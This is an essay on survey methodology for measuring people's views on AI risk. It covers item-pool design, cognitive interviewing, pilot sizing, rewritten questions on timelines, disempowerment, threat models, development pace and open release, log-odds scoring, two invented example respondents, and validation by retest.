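Suppose the organisers of public events about AI want to show people where they stand relative to each other, and to compare AI safety specialists with the rest of the audience. The population is then adults who follow news about AI, including specialists. The questions must therefore avoid jargon, and the answer scales must work both for people who put the risk at 0.01% and for people who put it at 80%. One question per axis is enough to compare the groups, but it gives only a rough estimate of each person's position.

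Boateng and colleagues recommend starting with at least twice as many items as the final version needs, and cite others who recommend five times as many. For five questions, that means 10 to 25 items. A pool of 40 is better here because it also has to represent everything the five answers are supposed to predict. It could contain six items on each of Dahlgren's five subjects and ten on other matters, such as the benefits of AI, its moral status, the difficulty of alignment and trust in governments.

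Many items can come from existing sets and surveys. Others should come from asking people in the target population what they disagree about, since a pool drawn only from forums about AI takeover would contain little about jobs or dictatorship. Boateng and colleagues advise making the pool broader than the researcher's theory of the subject, because later steps will remove whatever doesn't belong. Five to seven experts who didn't write the items should then judge whether each item is relevant and whether anything is missing.

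### Finding out how people read the items

In a cognitive interview, a researcher gives someone a draft question and finds out how they arrive at an answer. Willis (1999), in *Cognitive Interviewing*, describes four stages at which an answer can go wrong. Applied to a question about the probability of disempowerment, they are:

- comprehension, where one person takes "lose control" to include a human dictatorship and another doesn't;
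- retrieval from memory, where someone repeats a P(doom) they gave last year instead of thinking about this question;
- decision, where someone picks a number that will make them look sensible to their friends;
- response, where someone has to turn "pretty unlikely" into a percentage and could write either 5% or 0.1%.

One way to test a question is to ask people to think aloud as they answer it. Willis gives the example of a man asked how often he has talked to a doctor in the past year. He wonders whether to count a neighbour who is a doctor, his children's paediatrician and a chiropractor, and doesn't know what number to give. On a written form, he would have put down a number, and researchers would not have known that he was unsure whom to count.

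The other method is to ask follow-up questions, or probes, such as "Can you repeat the question in your own words?" or "How did you arrive at that answer?" Probes can suggest ideas that people hadn't considered, so Willis recommends listing all the reasonable possibilities instead of suggesting one. For example, "Did you count a permanent dictatorship?" encourages people to say yes. A more neutral probe would be "Were you thinking of AI systems in charge, a small group of people in charge, or both?"

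Thinking aloud also makes people think harder than usual, so an interviewee may reason their way to 2% when they would have said 10% in casual conversation. In the last round, it is more realistic to let people fill in the form alone and ask them about it afterwards, although they may forget their reasoning by then and make up an explanation.

Boateng and colleagues recommend 5 to 15 interviews over two or three rounds. This project needs more because it has two groups of respondents, specialists and laypeople, and a large pool of items. If each interview covers a third of the items, interviewing 15 people from each group will test every item on five specialists and five laypeople.

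Interviews are better for finding problems with a question than for finding solutions. According to the University of Michigan's *cognitive interviewing* guidelines, a change that fixes a question in one setting can make its answers harder to compare with those from other settings, and new wording may need another round of testing. For example, a researcher could improve the AI Impacts question about extinction, but would then lose the comparison with thousands of earlier answers. It may be best to put both the original and the revised version in the pool.

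### The pilot and the choice of five

A common rule is ten respondents per item, so the pilot of a 40-item pool needs about 400. Perhaps only 100 of them could be specialists, since recruiting even that many for earlier surveys was difficult. With a sample that small, results for specialists alone would be rough.

Researchers have begun to use simulated respondents for this kind of work. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) describes a 13-item scale of anxiety about AI that the researchers developed on data from language models and planned to validate on people before publication. Simulation might help weed out bad items cheaply. But a model could easily have learned from online arguments that short timelines and high risk go together, which is one of the things the pilot should test in real people.

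Choosing the set of five questions that best predicts the other 35 answers is better than dropping items that have a correlation below 0.3 with the rest. Many guides recommend the second method, but here it could remove openness and moral status. With six candidates for each of five subjects there are 6⁵ = 7,776 possible sets, and a computer can check them all. It can also check all 658,008 sets of five from the whole pool, ignoring the subjects. If the best of these does much better than the best of the 7,776, Dahlgren's five subjects are probably the wrong ones. The best of so many sets will have scored well partly by luck, so its score in the pilot will be too high.

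### The rewritten questions

Nobody has run this pilot, so the versions below are still candidates. They take account of the faults and wording effects described in earlier sections.

1. **Timeline.** By what year is there a 50% chance that AI will have changed the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did? You can also answer "already" or "never".
2. **Disempowerment.** Suppose AI does change the world that much and governments add no further AI rules. How likely is it that, within the following 50 years, AI will cause humanity to die out or permanently lose control of its future?
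3. **Threat model.** If that happened, what would be the cause? Divide 100 points among people using AI to kill or seize power, AI systems acting against people, and a gradual loss of influence that nobody intended.
4. **Slowdown.** Suppose every major country obeyed a treaty on how fast to develop the most powerful AI. Which pace would you choose, from 1 (stop) through 4 (today's pace) to 7 (as fast as possible)?
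5. **Openness.** Should governments ban, permit or require the release of the most powerful AI models for anyone to download and modify?

| Question | Change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline | A 50% chance instead of just "what year" | People no longer have to choose between their median and their single likeliest year. |
| Timeline | "Already" and "never" | Both groups now have an answer that fits. |
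| Timeline | The definition replaces the term "transformative AI" | Laypeople don't have to learn a term. |
| Disempowerment | 50 years from the change instead of a 2050 deadline | A late timeline no longer lowers the answer. |
| Disempowerment | Extinction or any permanent loss of control instead of "gradual disempowerment" | Someone who fears a sudden takeover no longer looks unworried. |
| Threat model | 100 points instead of two options | People can give a mixed answer, and harm that nobody intends has a place. |
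| Slowdown | Pace instead of heaviness of regulation | Strict privacy laws no longer count as a slowdown. |
| Slowdown | A treaty that everyone obeys | Fear of falling behind China no longer hides a wish to slow down. |
| Openness | Ban, permit or require | The libertarian and the security official no longer give the same answer. |
| Openness | No mention of equal access | The question no longer gives a reason to say yes. |

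The set still has some weaknesses. The first option in the threat-model question combines terrorists with a group seizing power, although the two fears support opposite views on openness. The pilot could list them separately for half the participants, who would divide their points among four causes instead of three, to test whether this better predicts their answers on openness. The treaty question measures what pace a person wants but not whether they would accept a slowdown by one country alone. "No further AI rules" will mean something different in 2030, so anyone who repeats the survey should name a fixed date.

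The openness question has only three possible answers, which probably makes it less reliable. Boateng and colleagues cite research by Krosnick and Presser in which scales with two or three points were less reliable than scales with five to seven. They recommend seven points when the answers run between opposites, as in the slowdown question. The openness question could also have more answers, such as "permit after a safety test", but each extra option makes the question harder to ask aloud.

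### What the extra precision costs

The new set is about 50% longer than the old one. The times below assume a reading speed of 240 words a minute, plus 75 seconds to think of a year or a probability, 45 seconds to form an opinion and 90 seconds to divide the points. These are guesses for someone who hasn't considered the questions before.

| Question | Words, original | Words, new | Time, original | Time, new |
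|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline | 25 | 31 | 81 s | 83 s |
| Disempowerment | 22 | 39 | 81 s | 85 s |
| Threat model | 26 | 34 | 52 s | 99 s |
| Slowdown | 12 | 34 | 48 s | 54 s |
| Openness | 21 | 20 | 50 s | 50 s |
| Total | 106 | 158 | 5.2 minutes | 6.2 minutes |

The 52 extra words take only 13 seconds to read. Most of the additional minute is spent dividing the points, so anyone short of time could ask for the likeliest cause instead and keep the definitions.

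People who have already formed their opinions would answer much faster. In *Validity and Reliability of the Korean Version of the Rushton Moral Resilience Scale–16*, 20 nurses trying out a 16-item questionnaire took 2.71 minutes on average, or about ten seconds an item. They were rating statements, though, which is easier than estimating the probability of disempowerment. The pilot should record how long each question takes.

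Word count also matters in conversation because a listener has to hold all 39 words of the disempowerment question in mind at once. The speaker can split the question by first getting agreement on the assumptions ("Say it does arrive, and there's no new regulation") and then asking for the probability.

### Scoring a date

For a timeline scored from −1 to 1, a scale based on equal ratios is more useful than one based on equal numbers of years, because the difference between 2 years and 12 usually matters more than the difference between 72 and 82. If *t* is the number of years until the person's date, up to 100, one suitable rule is

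score = 1 − 2 × log(1 + *t*) ÷ log(101)

In 2026 this gives 0.30 for 2030, −0.39 for 2050 and −1 for 2126 or later. If someone keeps answering 2050, their score will rise every year as the date gets closer, so anyone tracking opinion should also keep the years people gave.

"Already" and "never" aren't dates, so each should have its own place on the plot, just beyond the end of the axis. A person with consistent beliefs who answers "never" thinks the chance of such AI ever arriving is below 50%. If interviewees think "never" requires certainty, "probably never" would be better wording.

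A researcher can summarise a group's answers by treating "never" as later than any year and reporting the median. If five people answer 2030, 2035, 2045, 2080 and "never", the median is 2045. To calculate a mean, the researcher would have to invent a year for "never". Using 2200 would give a mean of 2078, and using 3000 would give 2238.

### Scoring a probability

Log-odds separate probabilities of 1% and 0.01%, which nearly coincide on the linear scale 2*p* − 1. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and taking the logarithm turns equal ratios of odds into equal distances. Dividing the base-10 logarithm by 4 makes the scale run from −1 at 0.01% to 1 at 99.99%.

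| Probability | Linear score: 2*p* − 1 | Log-odds score: log₁₀(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) ÷ 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1% | −0.98 | −0.50 |
| 10% | −0.80 | −0.24 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 0.50 |

A drawback of the log-odds scale is that it compresses the middle, so everything from 10% to 90% takes up less than a quarter of the axis. It also gives a lot of weight to very small probabilities, which people estimate badly. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT* explains that people usually treat a tiny chance as zero, but give it too much weight once they are asked to think about it. A person who says 0.1% one week and 1% two weeks later moves by 0.25 on this scale, slightly more than someone who goes from 10% to 50%.

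When Rethink Priorities asked Americans how likely AI was to cause extinction by 2100, the most common answer was around 1% but the median was around 15%. Neither scale suits every audience, but log-odds are probably better for plotting answers spread this widely, as long as the points are labelled with the original percentages. An answer of 0% has no log-odds, so it has to go at the bottom of the scale with everything below 0.01%.

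The form should also make small probabilities easy to express. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) suggests that below 1%, expected frequencies may be more useful than percentages. It advises against using "1 in X" for comparisons, because some people think 1 in 700 is a bigger risk than 1 in 500, since 700 is the larger number. A box marked "or ___ in 10,000" avoids this by keeping the second number fixed.

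Numbers are better than phrases such as "very unlikely" for comparing people's views. People attach different meanings to the same phrase, so a listener couldn't tell whether two people who both say "unlikely" agree. However, *Insights into Flood Risk Misperceptions of Homeowners in the Dutch River Delta* cites a study of flu vaccination in which a question answered in words predicted people's behaviour better than one answered in percentages.

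### Two invented respondents

Ana and Ben are invented. Each gives a 10% chance that AI will cause extinction or a permanent loss of human control this century.

Ana is almost certain that AI will transform the world by 2100. Without new rules she would put the risk at 20%, but she expects governments to halve it, which makes her overall estimate about 10%. Ben thinks such AI has only a one-in-eight chance of arriving this century and will probably never arrive. If it did, he would put the risk at 80%, and he doesn't expect governments to make any difference, so his overall estimate is also about 10% (0.125 × 0.8 = 0.1).

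| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| P(doom) this century | 10% | 10% |
| Timeline | 2032 | Never |
| Disempowerment | 20% | 80% |
| Threat model (misuse / AI systems / gradual) | 70 / 10 / 20 | 10 / 70 / 20 |
| Slowdown | 5 | 2 |
| Openness | Ban | Ban nothing, require nothing: permit |

The plot below has a strip for each question, which is easier to read on paper than Dahlgren's three-dimensional plot would be. A is Ana and B is Ben. Pace scores are (answer − 4) ÷ 3. Release scores are −1 for "ban", 0 for "permit" and 1 for "require". For the threat model, each letter stands for ten points, with M for misuse, S for AI systems and G for gradual loss.

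```
Timeline        never  B -----....==============A=======..........  already
Disempowerment  0.01%    .................A.....B.................  99.99%
Pace            stop     .......B...................A.............  fastest
Release         ban      A...................B....................  require
                         -1                  0                   1

Threat model    Ana      MMMMMMMSGG
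                Ben      MSSSSSSSGG
```

The double line on the timeline shows how unsure Ana is. She gives a 10% chance of such AI by 2028 and a 90% chance by 2060. Ben's dashes begin at 2090, when his probability reaches 10%, and run off the end of the axis. These ranges require two extra questions, which an organiser might ask only people who want a detailed plot.

A plot should also show measurement error, which is separate from Ana's uncertainty about the future. Once a retest has measured the size of this error, a shaded band around each point could show it.

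### Testing the five on new respondents

The first test is how well the five answers predict the rest. About 250 new people would answer the five questions before the 35 unused items, so that the unused items can't influence their answers to the five. The researcher would then use the formulas from the pilot to predict each person's other answers, and calculate what share of the variance the predictions explain. Repeating the calculation for P(doom) alone, and for five items picked at random, would show how much better the chosen set predicts.

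Even a perfect set couldn't fully predict answers to the unused items, because those answers also contain measurement error. If an item has a reliability of 0.5, no prediction can be expected to explain more than half of its variance. A set that explains 25% of the variance therefore explains half of what could be predicted.

The second test is stability. About 100 people should answer the five questions again after two weeks. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) reports a two-week correlation of 0.65 for the total score on its 13-item scale, and coefficients from 0.36 to 0.64 for single items. Answers about AI risk might be more stable than this because people have firm opinions, or less stable because the probabilities are hard to estimate.

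With those coefficients, Ana and Ben would be hard to tell apart on disempowerment. If the middle answer is 5% and about two-thirds of people answer between 1% and 25%, the standard deviation is roughly 0.2 on the log-odds scale. With a reliability of 0.64, the typical error is 0.2 × √0.36 = 0.12, and two people need to be about 0.33 apart before a listener can be confident that they differ. Ana and Ben answered 20% and 80%, which are only 0.30 apart. A listener would have to distinguish them mainly by their answers on the timeline and the threat model.

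The researcher should also compare the average answers from the two rounds, because a correlation can miss a shift that affects everyone. If everyone's estimate doubled after a frightening news story, people would keep the same order and the correlation could stay high. Asking people whether they remembered their first answer would help show how much of the stability comes from memory.

The third test is whether specialists and laypeople interpret the questions the same way. The usual method is to compare specialists and laypeople whose answers to the other questions suggest similar views, because a difference between the groups' overall averages may only mean that specialists are more worried. Suppose that among people with the same average score on the pool's other questions about danger, laypeople put the chance of disempowerment at 30% and specialists put it at 12%. Then the groups either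 understand the question differently or use percentages differently.

Two checks can separate these explanations. One is to describe a few futures, such as a benevolent AI government or a permanent human dictatorship, and ask which count as a loss of control. If the groups disagree, the wording is at fault. The other is to count answers of exactly 0%, 50% and 100%. According to *Touching beliefs*, frequent use of these numbers can hide a poor grasp of probability, and 50% may just mean "I don't know".

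If laypeople use 50% this way, a short explanation might help. The survey in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) defined anything above 50% for respondents as more likely than not, and 0% as certain not to happen. An explanation like this would add a few dozen words, so it should go on a form for the public but not on one for forecasters.

### When to replace a question

A new item should replace one of the five if three conditions hold. First, the set predicts the unused answers better with the new item than with the old one, by more than chance would explain and in at least two samples. Second, the new item is about as stable and as widely understood as the old one. Third, nobody needs the answer to the old item for its own sake.

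Suppose the five questions explain 25% of the variance in specialists' other answers. Replacing the question about openness with one about the difficulty of alignment raises this to 29%, while replacing it with one about AI's moral status lowers it to 22%. If the aim is a general picture of specialists' views, the alignment question should replace the openness question. But if the organisers are planning a debate about open weights, the openness question should stay, regardless of how much variance it explains.

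A question about the difficulty of alignment is most likely to be worth including when surveying specialists, who have detailed opinions about it, whereas many laypeople would have to guess. It could replace the question on disempowerment, instead of the one on openness, if specialists gave nearly the same answers on disempowerment but for different reasons.

This rule will rarely select a question about moral status, because in Field's survey, views on moral status hardly correlated with anything else. Such a question belongs in the set when the answer itself matters, for example at a meeting about legal protection for AI systems. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* offers a format for a related question, asking AI researchers and the public for the probability that AI will have subjective experience by certain years. But having experiences is different from deserving moral consideration,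 so a question about one can't simply replace a question about the other.

A question can also become less informative as people's answers converge. If 90% of people give the same answer to a yes-or-no question, it provides at most 0.47 bits of information, less than half as much as a question that splits people evenly. This will happen to the timeline question once most people answer "already". Before replacing it, the researcher should ask the same people both the old and the new question at least once. Otherwise nobody will be able to tell whether a jump in the results came from a change of opinion or from the change of question.
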